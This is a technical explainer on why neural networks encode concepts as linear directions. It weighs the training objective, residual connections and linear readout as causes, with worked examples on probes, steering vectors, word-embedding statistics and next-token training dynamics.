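# Why neural networks encode concepts as directions: training objective or residual connections

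## What does it mean for a concept to be encoded linearly, and what does each explanation predict?

The linear representation hypothesis is that trained neural networks encode concepts, such as a person's gender or the language of a text, as directions in the space of their internal numbers. The idea grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues observed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step turned male words into female ones. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

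Much practical work relies on the hypothesis. Researchers use simple linear classifiers to detect concepts in a model's internal state, and they change the model's behaviour by shifting that state in a chosen direction. They offer different explanations for why such simple tools work on a network with many nonlinear parts. Some credit the training objective and the data, others the connections that add each layer's output to a running sum, and others the linear maps through which later parts of the network receive information. If the architecture is the cause, the tools might not work on a new architecture.

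### A language model with two coordinates

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Each of its layers receives a vector of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new vector, called the layer's activation, or hidden state, for that input. The unembedding, a linear map applied after the last layer, holds one vector per token and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the final activation. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

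Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. The first tracks royalty and the second tracks gender. The unembedding vectors are (0, −1) for "man", (0, 1) for "woman", (2, −1) for "king" and (2, 1) for "queen". Suppose the text "Long live the" produces the final activation (2, −0.5). The scores are 4.5 for "king", 3.5 for "queen", 0.5 for "man" and −0.5 for "woman", and softmax converts them to probabilities of about 72%, 26%, 1.3% and 0.5%.

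Training uses a penalty called softmax cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. Here the penalty is 0.33 if the next token is "king" and 1.33 if it is "queen". Gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average penalty over the training text.

A linear probe for gender multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds the results and checks which side of a cutoff the total falls on. With weights (0, 1) and a cutoff of zero, the activation above scores −0.5, which the probe classifies as male. In a real model, the researcher has to fit the weights to labelled examples. Steering means adding a vector to the activation. Adding (0, 1) gives (2, 0.5), which swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" without changing their combined probability.

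A layer with a residual connection outputs x + F(x), its input plus the function it computes, instead of F(x) alone. Transformers, which most current language models use, have residual connections around every attention layer (which moves information between tokens) and every MLP layer (a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately). If a layer receives (2, 0.3) and computes (0, −0.8), it passes (2, −0.5) to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They describe each layer as reading from the stream through one linear projection and adding its result through another.

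### Four claims under one name

People who call a concept "linearly encoded" may mean that a linear probe can decode it, that its direction is the same in every context, that activations are sums of concept directions, or that adding the direction changes behaviour as intended. All four hold in the toy model, but in general some can hold without the others, and an explanation of one may not explain the rest.

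Decoding, or linear accessibility, is the weakest sense of linear encoding. It requires only that some linear map, with an offset, can recover the concept from the activations of some set of inputs with tolerably few errors. The network itself doesn't have to use that map.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the standard definition of the constant-direction claim in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They take pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine", and subtract one word's unembedding vector from the other's. The concept has a linear representation if every such difference is a positive multiple of a single vector v, so the differences may vary in length but must all point the same way. In the toy model, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both equal (0, 2), which meets the definition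 exactly.

Park and colleagues define the direction for activations similarly, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which change the target concept but not unrelated ones. They prove that the word-side direction acts as a probe. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between the two are linear in the final activation, and the same direction works for every such pair. They also prove that the context-side direction acts as a steering vector, so adding it to an activation strengthens the target concept without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. The two directions may differ under the ordinary inner product, because re-encoding the activations can change the angles while leaving every prediction the same. Park and colleagues therefore construct a different inner product under which the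 directions match.

Real models meet the definition only roughly. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, differences between matched words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. This is decent evidence of a shared direction, though it comes only from the last layer of one model.

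Parallelism is a graded version of the definition. It is the cosine similarity between the vectors produced by changing one concept in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show that a parallelism of 1 is equivalent to the cone condition. They also trained an image network on pictures of simple 3D shapes and found that its parallelism leveled off well below 1, so intermediate values matter.

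### A probe that works on royals and fails on commoners

The difference between decoding and parallelism is easiest to see with an XOR coordinate, whose sign depends on whether two concepts match. In this example, gender is +1 for female and −1 for male, and royalty is +1 for royal and −1 for common. The activation has three coordinates: gender, royalty, and twice their product.

| Word | Activation | Score from a probe fitted on royals, weights (1, 0, 2) | Score from a probe fitted on all four, weights (1, 0, 0) |
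|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (1, 1, 2) | 5, female | 1, female |
| king | (−1, 1, −2) | −5, male | −1, male |
| woman | (1, −1, −2) | −3, male (wrong) | 1, female |
| man | (−1, −1, 2) | 3, female (wrong) | −1, male |

The last column shows that gender is perfectly decodable here. But a probe fitted only on kings and queens will also use the third coordinate, because that coordinate correlates with gender among royals. The correlation reverses among commoners, so the probe misclassifies every commoner. "Queen" minus "king" is (2, 0, 4) and "woman" minus "man" is (2, 0, −4), which gives a parallelism of −0.6.

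Yang and colleagues express this as a formula. Parallelism equals (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared size of the XOR component divided by the squared size of the concept's own component. In the table, ν is 4. If the third coordinate shrinks to ±0.5, ν falls to 0.25, parallelism rises to 0.6, and a probe fitted on royals classifies commoners correctly, but with a smaller margin.

They also estimate how often a transferred probe will err when activations scatter around their averages. The error rate is about Φ(−αd/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the parallelism, and d is the gap between the two classes in the new context, measured in standard deviations along the probe. With a gap of four standard deviations, the error rate is about 2% for a parallelism of 1, 12% for 0.6, and 50% for 0, which is no better than chance. A high probe score on the data a researcher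 happened to collect is therefore weak evidence of a constant direction.

### Sums of directions, and why a probe is a poor steering vector

The third claim is that activations are weighted sums of fixed concept vectors. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write an activation f as f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where each z is the amount of some concept in the text and each a is the vector for that concept. They distinguish this from linear accessibility, which requires each concept to have a probe vector b whose inner product with f equals z.

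Activations can be exact sums of concept vectors without each concept being linearly decodable, although writers have often treated the two properties as the same. Consider a model with a single coordinate, where being female adds 1 and being royal adds 2. Then "man" is at 0, "woman" at 1, "king" at 2 and "queen" at 3. Gender always contributes the same step of +1, yet no cutoff on the line separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2. A nonlinear rule (odd or even) recovers gender without error. Linear accessibility is usually a weaker claim than parallelism, as the XOR table illustrates, but in one dimension even perfect parallelism does not guarantee it. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding in general needs more dimensions than nonlinear decoding.

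Their distinction between a concept's own vector and its probe vector matters when editing an activation. Suppose royalty contributes (1, 0) and being female contributes (1, 1). The gender probe must have zero dot product with the royalty vector, so it is (0, 1). The royalty probe must have zero dot product with the female vector, so it is (1, −1). Adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the royalty reading unchanged. Adding the gender probe (0, 1) instead also raises the gender reading by 1, but lowers the royalty reading by 1.

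Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix A, a steering vector is also multiplied by A, but a probe is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Treating one as the other requires choosing an inner product, which most papers do without comment. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

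### When adding the direction does what it should

Most users care about the claim that concept directions can steer a model, and one of the LLaMA-2 experiments clearly supports it. Given the context "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". Park and colleagues then added increasing multiples of the male-to-female direction to the final activation, and "queen" became the most likely next word. At the largest multiple, "king" was no longer in the top five. The relative odds of "king" and the capitalised "King" barely changed, as the theory predicts.

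Steering also fails in some cases where a probe can detect the concept. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and none improved accuracy, although the same code did steer the model's refusals. This case is weak evidence on its own, because always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, close to the probe's accuracy. Liu cites a stronger case from Basu and colleagues on hazards in clinical triage, where the internal signal reached 98% on a scale where chance is 50%, but four kinds of intervention failed to use it.

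*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the unembedding to explain why a concept can be readable but hard to steer. The final readout is close to linear, so the effect of adding a direction depends on how the unembedding maps that direction to logits, and some concepts are present in the activations without lining up with the output. For example, if the two-coordinate model had a third coordinate that also tracked gender, and every token's unembedding vector had a zero in that coordinate, a probe could read gender from it perfectly, but adding to it would change no probability.

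*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* describes a further complication with steering at an earlier layer. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, but every later layer also recomputes its own contribution from the altered input, and those computations are nonlinear. The additive architecture therefore doesn't guarantee any particular final effect, though additive interventions often work in practice.

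Parallelism and steering seem to be related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering succeeds more often when the difference vectors from individual training pairs point in similar directions. A plausible reason is that steering adds the same vector in every context, so if the right vector varies between contexts, the average may suit none of them. But the finding is a correlation, and steering along a consistent direction would still fail if that direction had no effect on the output.

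### Linear where, and for which concept?

Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset. Most papers rely only on the claim that *some* features are directions. No counterexample can refute this claim, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature isn't one of them. The stronger claim that *all* features are directions is testable and looks false. Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

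These details can change whether a concept counts as linearly encoded. Probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello distinguished black from white stones with 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. Similarly, the GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a concept is linearly encoded should name all four items and state whether the claim concerns the formation of a representation (a linear map can recover the feature) or its use (intervening on the feature changes the output accordingly).

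Specifying the layer matters when explaining why concepts are encoded linearly. The main theorems about linear encoding cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, but in experiments, probes and steering tend to work best in middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The objective account attributes linear encoding to the training objective and the data. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that softmax cross-entropy and the implicit bias of gradient descent (its tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit equally well) together promote parallel directions, and that this result is "not specific to the choice of model architecture".

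According to the residual account, linear encoding comes from additive residual connections. This account builds on Elhage and colleagues' observation that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer actively removes it. A concept written as a vector can therefore remain the same vector for every later component that reads it.

On the linear-reader account, networks encode concepts linearly because their later parts read activations through linear maps, chiefly the unembedding and the matrices that attention uses to copy information between tokens. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature decoded through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

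These accounts can all be true at once. Saurez and colleagues describe their account as complementary to Jiang and colleagues', and they list an additive residual stream among their assumptions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* suggests another combination, in which residual connections make additive functions easier for gradient descent to learn. The accounts also address different claims. Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern parallelism, Saurez and colleagues start from decoding, and the residual account bears most directly on sums and steering. An experiment that reports only probe accuracy may therefore not measure what one of them explains.

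The table gives the predictions that follow if each account is the main cause on its own.

| Account | Remove the residual connections | Replace the linear readout with a nonlinear one | Change the data or the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Directions survive if the network still learns the task equally well | Unclear: the broad version expects directions to survive, but the theorems assume a linear readout | Directions shift, weaken or disappear, even with the architecture fixed |
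| Residual | Directions weaken, especially across middle layers, and steering carries less far | Little change in layers that still add to a running sum | Different concepts may gain directions, but the additive form stays |
| Linear-reader | Little change while each layer still begins with a linear map | Directions become optional wherever no linear map reads the activation | Different concepts may gain directions, but whatever a linear map reads stays linear |

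Replacing the readout (the middle column) is a poor way to distinguish the objective account from the linear-reader account, because it changes both supposed causes at once. The inner product between activation and unembedding vector is part of the loss that Jiang and colleagues analyse. Removing residual connections is more informative, since only the residual account predicts much damage. Even then, the networks compared must have learned the task about equally well, because deep networks without residual connections are harder to train, and a network that never learned a concept would lack a direction for it on any of the three accounts.

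## How much of the linear structure comes from the statistics of the data?

A word-embedding model holds a table of vectors and has no stack of layers or residual connections. Yet the king-and-queen analogy, which Mikolov and colleagues described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), appears in these vectors, so residual connections can't have caused it there.

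### From counts to vectors

The skip-gram version of word2vec, the best-known embedding model, learns to predict which words appear near a given word. It learns two vectors for every word, one representing the word itself and one representing it as a neighbour of other words (*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, 2013). Training raises the inner product between a word's own vector and the neighbour vectors of the words that often appear close to it.

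This amounts to summarising a table of counts. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) the frequency with which i and j appear within a few words of each other. If the two words were unrelated, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). The ratio M(i,j) = P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) measures how often they co-occur relative to chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Two words that co-occur three times as often as chance predicts have a PMI of ln 3, or about 1.1.

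*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that a common way of training skip-gram implicitly factorises the PMI matrix, shifted by a constant. With enough dimensions, the inner product of a word vector and a neighbour vector equals the two words' PMI minus that constant. GloVe, the other widely used model of the time, fits the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts directly. With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors can keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix, which are its leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and that number becomes one of the word's coordinates.

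### Attributes multiply, logarithms add

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why a table of word co-occurrence counts would contain parallelograms. The model defines each word only by binary attributes, such as royal or common and female or male. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of each attribute are equally common, and an attribute of strength s multiplies two words' co-occurrence ratio by 1 + s if they agree on it and by 1 − s if they disagree.

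This example uses the model's rule with four words and two attributes, with invented strengths of 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender.

| Pair | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio M | Logarithm of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, king | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 0.652 |
| king, queen | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.247 |
| king, man | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | −0.734 |
| king, woman | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | −1.139 |

Changing the gender of the second word lowers the ratio by 0.64 if that word is royal and by 0.16 if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio drops by 0.405 in both cases, because multiplying the ratio by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, whatever the other attributes are.

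Vectors with one coordinate per attribute can reproduce the logarithms. In this example, "queen" is at (0.83, 0.45), "king" at (0.83, −0.45), "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45) and "man" at (−0.83, −0.45). The inner product of any two of these vectors, minus 0.24, equals the logarithm in the table to within rounding. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is exactly "queen". The step from male to female is (0, 0.90) for both royals and commoners, so parallelism is 1.

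The result is different if the vectors have to fit the ratios themselves. Write r and g for a word's royalty and gender, each +1 or −1, and r′ and g′ for those of the other word. The ratio is then

M = (1 + 0.6rr′)(1 + 0.2gg′) = 1 + 0.6rr′ + 0.2gg′ + 0.12rr′gg′.

The last term needs its own coordinate, proportional to royalty times gender. This is the XOR coordinate that made a probe fitted on royals fail on commoners. Its squared size is 0.12, against 0.2 for the gender coordinate, so their ratio ν is 0.6, and Yang and colleagues' formula gives a parallelism of 0.25. Taking the logarithm removes the cross term.

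A model with too few dimensions to store the cross term would still form a perfect parallelogram from the raw ratios, because it would keep the three larger terms and drop the cross term. But if the vocabulary had a third attribute of strength 0.1, the royalty-gender product would rank above it, and the vectors would gain the XOR coordinate before one for the third attribute. Korchinski and colleagues find that real attributes vary widely in strength, so products of strong attributes should often rank above weaker attributes.

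They tested the prediction on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families. They solved more analogies with vectors built from the logarithms than with vectors built from the raw ratios, and accuracy with the logarithms levelled off rather than falling sharply as they added dimensions.

The theorem is partly a restatement of its main assumption. If changing "king" to "queen" multiplies the odds of each neighbouring word by the same factor as changing "man" to "woman", the logarithms of those odds must differ by the same vector in both pairs. The substantive claim is that real text comes close to meeting this assumption. Obvious exceptions include words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies, both of which Korchinski and colleagues mention.

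### Deleting the pairs

Analogies between word vectors don't seem to depend on sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed such sentences from the training text, and the analogies persisted.

The attribute model explains why analogies survive when the entries linking gendered word pairs are erased. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the matrix, and only 256 of those entries link a word to its exact counterpart of the other gender. Erasing them perturbs the matrix by an amount of order 16 (the square root of 256), while the eigenvalues that carry the attributes are of order 256. The gender direction depends on how male and female words co-occur with all the other words, and nearly all of those co-occurrences remain. Korchinski and colleagues erased the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia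 matrix and found that accuracy barely fell. In simulations with twelve attributes, analogies also survived the removal of 85% of the words, along with added noise.

In these models, at least, filtering the most explicit examples of a concept out of the training data would do little to remove its direction.

### Months form a circle

The same statistics can also produce curved structure, and the months of the year are the standard example. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. January and February, for example, co-occur about as often as November and December. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

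The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry on a cycle are sine and cosine waves. Nearby months co-occur most, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The two leading coordinates of month m are proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Faster waves add smaller ripples in additional dimensions.

"One month later" is a rotation of the circle rather than a concept direction, because no single vector moves every month forward by one. The step from January to February is perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August. Some concepts are still linearly accessible on the circle. For example, a straight line separates the winter months from the summer months.

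Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The theory explains why linear probes can read the year from this curve even though it is bent. The curve's coordinates are waves of increasing frequency, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r when it uses the r leading coordinates of an evenly spaced sequence. For places on a map, which have two underlying coordinates, the bound shrinks as 1/√r. They derive the bound for periodic sequences, but word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted trend. Decoding the year with a linear probe is therefore no evidence that years lie along a line.

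They also ran a deletion test, in which they replaced every month-month entry in the Wikipedia matrix with the value expected by chance and left all other entries alone. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their paper describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, which is slightly different because deleting whole sentences would also have changed how months co-occur with other words.

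The likely reason is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. The circle also came back in a smaller test with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. When the seasonal words were replaced with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the order of the months was lost.

The same word vectors can contain both circles and parallelograms. Karkada and colleagues analyse a vocabulary in which each word has a season and several binary attributes, all independent of one another. The PMI is then a sum of one term for the season and one for each attribute, and these terms occupy perpendicular parts of the space. This refines the linear representation hypothesis. Because PMI is a logarithm, attributes that are independent in the data contribute to the word vectors additively. Each contribution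 can vary along a line, around a circle or over some other shape, depending on how the values of that attribute co-occur.

### Chords, stars and family trees

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument from translations to general symmetry groups. A symmetry group here is a set of rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. Its theorems show that the group determines which functions make up the coordinates, and the text determines only how large each one is.

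One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry group contains transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. An approximation that assumed perfect symmetry reproduced the chord co-occurrence matrix with an R² of 0.82. Under this symmetry, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The leading pair of coordinates matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the chords followed the order of the circle of fifths.

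Another test concerned 188 stars and constellations, which earlier work had found arranged on a sphere inside large language models. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates of their representations should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the expected sequence of harmonics in five of seven language models, and a weaker version in word vectors built from four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 words. In text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia, co-occurrence was almost unrelated to sky position (a correlation of 0.01). The kind of text therefore mattered more than the amount. The positive result from the guides is less surprising, however, because the researchers had picked them out of 24 astronomy books for having statistics that tracked sky position.

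Hierarchies produce something closer to ordinary directions. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Words closer together in this tree co-occur more often. They use this pattern to prove that, in an idealised tree, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, the second coordinate separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

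The same pattern appeared in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. Park and colleagues had found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's own vector, and attributed this to what the model needs to do with the concepts. Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-right angle from co-occurrence alone.

The theorems cover only word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted month and year shapes in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, so the match extends beyond the unembedding. However, Gemma also has residual connections, linear readers and a softmax loss. Its agreement with the theory shows that co-occurrence predicts the geometry well, but not that co-occurrence would be enough to produce it without those other features.

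### The same network on more varied pictures

A cleaner test keeps the network fixed and changes only the data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh reported such an experiment in *Beyond Decodability* (ICLR 2025 workshop) and described it more fully in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained a ResNet-50 image network to name two properties of each picture, such as shape and colour. With n values per property, there are n² combinations. The network saw only some of them in training and then had to classify the rest.

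They then tested whether a linear probe could decode each property from the activations on pictures covering all combinations. On the same pictures, they used R² to measure how well the activations fitted a sum of one vector per property, such as a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square".

| Share of combinations seen in training | Linear decoding | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
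|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
| About 25–75% | reaches 100% | beginning to emerge | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | stays near 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

Training on more images of the same combinations did not help much. With three values per property and up to four times as many training images, accuracy still fell by 60–80% on unseen combinations. The researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, so stopping training at the wrong time can't explain the failures.

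ResNet-50 has residual connections, and linear classifiers read its final activations. Both were present in every condition, so neither was sufficient for additive structure, although decoding was already perfect well before that structure was strong. This is the best evidence in this area that data have an effect of their own. However, it comes from simple images with two labelled properties, and it is weak evidence about whether residual connections help once the data are varied enough.

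Additive structure also helps networks generalise to new combinations of properties. Uselis and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sums of suitably independent property vectors, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that handles all the others. For ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 combinations out of 100. A follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), argues the converse, that under standard training, a network that generalises reliably to new combinations must have additive and perpendicular components. Large pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINO, have this structure only in part, and those with more of it generalise better. The theorem gives a reason why additive structure is useful but doesn't explain how gradient descent finds it.

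### The loss supplies the logarithm

A serious objection to crediting the data for the word-vector results is that the vectors come from a loss that already contains a logarithm and an inner product. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) describes its method as a "global log-bilinear regression model". Bilinear means that the prediction is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. The data may supply independent attributes, but the loss requires vectors to add where probabilities multiply.

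In the four-word example, fitting the raw ratios in full gives a parallelism of 0.25 for gender, while fitting their logarithms gives 1 from the same counts. Karkada and colleagues' theory uses a bounded approximation to the logarithm, 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), which would give about 0.85. In the same comparison on Wikipedia text, changing only the target from raw ratios to logarithms changed how many analogies worked. Levy and Goldberg also found that skip-gram did better on analogies than a plain factorisation by singular value decomposition, and they conjectured that this was because skip-gram's loss weights word pairs unequally.

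The loss alone does not fully determine the geometry. Because each word has two vectors, a change of coordinates can leave every prediction the same, as it can with activations and unembedding vectors. Exactly parallel steps stay parallel under such a change, but a circle can become an ellipse, and a parallelism of 0.6 can become almost anything below 1. Karkada and colleagues get definite shapes by assuming that the two sets of vectors start at matching scales, a balance that gradient descent then preserves. Part of the predicted geometry therefore comes from implicit bias, which is also central to Jiang and colleagues' theorems about next-token training.

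*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) isolates the effect of training in a simulation where two hidden variables generate the inputs to a small nonlinear network. A linear function of those variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the network's activations before training, 78% after training to recover the variables with a linear readout, and 99% when training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A linear probe decoded the variables almost perfectly in all three cases. The data and architecture were the same throughout, so the difference came from training.

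The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that statistics alone make concepts linear. It is much weaker against the objective account, which attributes linearity to the training objective and the data together. It also does not rule out the linear-reader account, because the inner product in a word-embedding loss is itself a linear reader. Word vectors do count against the claim that residual connections are necessary, since their analogies arose in models without residual connections.

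## How does next-token training push concepts onto directions?

The last step of a language model has the same form as a word-embedding loss, except that one of the two vectors represents all the preceding text instead of a single word. Jiang and colleagues build on this similarity in the most detailed argument that the training objective is why concepts become directions. They study an idealised version of next-token prediction with no network, and prove that training can make concept steps parallel by matching the odds between words that the text allows, or by lowering the probability of words that the text rules out.

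### Contexts fix some concepts, tokens fix all of them

In this setup, language expresses m binary concepts, such as royal or common and female or male. Each combination of values has its own token, so a token reveals the value of every concept. "Queen", for example, means royal and female. A context (the text so far) fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token depends only on the concepts that the context fixes, so here the probability of "queen" is the probability that a royal is female.

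With three concepts there are 8 tokens, because each concept is either on or off in a token, and 27 kinds of context, because a context can also leave a concept open. The concepts may depend on one another, and Jiang and colleagues represent these dependencies as a graph. Once a concept's neighbours in the graph are known, the other concepts give no further information about it.

The learner gives each context x a vector f(x), corresponding to the final activation, and each token y an unembedding vector g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the score of y after x, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. f and g are lookup tables with no shared weights, so training can move each vector separately. The question is whether training makes g("queen") − g("king") point in the same direction as g("woman") − g("man").

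### Equal odds lead to equal steps

Softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. For "queen" and "king" this leaves

ln [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)).

The right-hand side is the inner product of the final activation with the gender step. If the learned log-odds of gender are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and for every pair of words that differ only in gender, then every gender step has the same inner product with each of those activations. Two vectors that have the same inner product with each vector in a set have the same projection onto the set's span, so all the gender steps have the same projection onto the span of those activations.

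For example, suppose that about 40% of royals and 40% of commoners are female. The log-odds are then about −0.4 in both groups. Let the final activation be (3, −0.2) after a text that fixes "royal" and (−3, −0.2) after one that fixes "common". A gender step (a, b) has to satisfy

3a − 0.2b = −0.4 and −3a − 0.2b = −0.4.

The only solution is a = 0 and b = 2. So "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both equal (0, 2), and their parallelism is 1. The argument resembles the theory of word vectors, where taking logarithms also turned equal ratios into equal differences.

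The theorem covers only the space spanned by contexts that leave the concept open. If the vectors had a third coordinate, and both context vectors were zero there, one gender step could be (0, 2, 5) and the other (0, 2, −1). The equations would still hold, but the cosine similarity between the two steps would be about −0.08.

Accurate prediction is also not enough to meet the condition on the odds, because the theorem requires constant odds even for words that the context rules out. Jiang and colleagues point out that independent concepts have constant odds, and they treat independence as a case where the theorem applies. But after a text that fixes "common", both "king" and "queen" have a true probability of zero, so the learner has no true odds to match. If each pair of words had to match the odds only where those words can occur, each step would have to satisfy only one of the two equations.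 Then "queen" minus "king" could be (−0.13, 0) and "woman" minus "man" could be (0.13, 0), which are opposite directions.

The result is weaker still when concepts depend on each other. If a concept has k neighbours in the graph, its steps can span up to 2ᵏ dimensions. For instance, if the share of women differs between royals and commoners, gender has one neighbour and its steps may span two dimensions. Most real concepts correlate with several others, so matching the odds would rarely be enough to produce a single direction.

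### Ruling out the wrong word

Texts that fix gender, such as "She is the", add a constraint that the log-odds theorem doesn't include. After this text, "queen" must be more likely than "king", and "woman" more likely than "man". The final activation must therefore have a positive inner product with both gender steps, so the steps can't point in opposite directions.

The model's odds of "king" against "queen" after a female context are exp(−f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))). The true odds are zero, but softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the inner product. After a male context, it can do the same by making the inner product more negative.

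Jiang and colleagues recognised this as a binary classification problem. The two data points are the activations for "female" and "male", and the gender step acts as the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates them. Many weight vectors would do this, but in 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on such a loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest data points. This tendency is the implicit bias in the objective account. The two data points are the same for every pair of gendered words, so every gender step approaches the same direction.

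In the following example, the activation is fixed at (1, 1) for "female" and (1, −1) for "male", so the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). The two gender steps start in opposite directions and follow gradient descent with very small updates.

| "Queen" minus "king" | "Woman" minus "man" | Parallelism | Highest odds of a wrong-gender word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 2.7 |
| (0.42, 1) | (−0.42, 1) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
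| (0.16, 2) | (−0.16, 2) | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| (0.06, 3) | (−0.06, 3) | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The context with the larger error has the larger gradient, which pushes the first coordinate towards zero. The second coordinate helps in both contexts, so it keeps growing. Each extra unit of length takes roughly three times as long to add as the previous one, because the gradients shrink with the errors. But the steps are almost parallel well before the probabilities of the wrong words become negligible, so alignment can happen before training ends.

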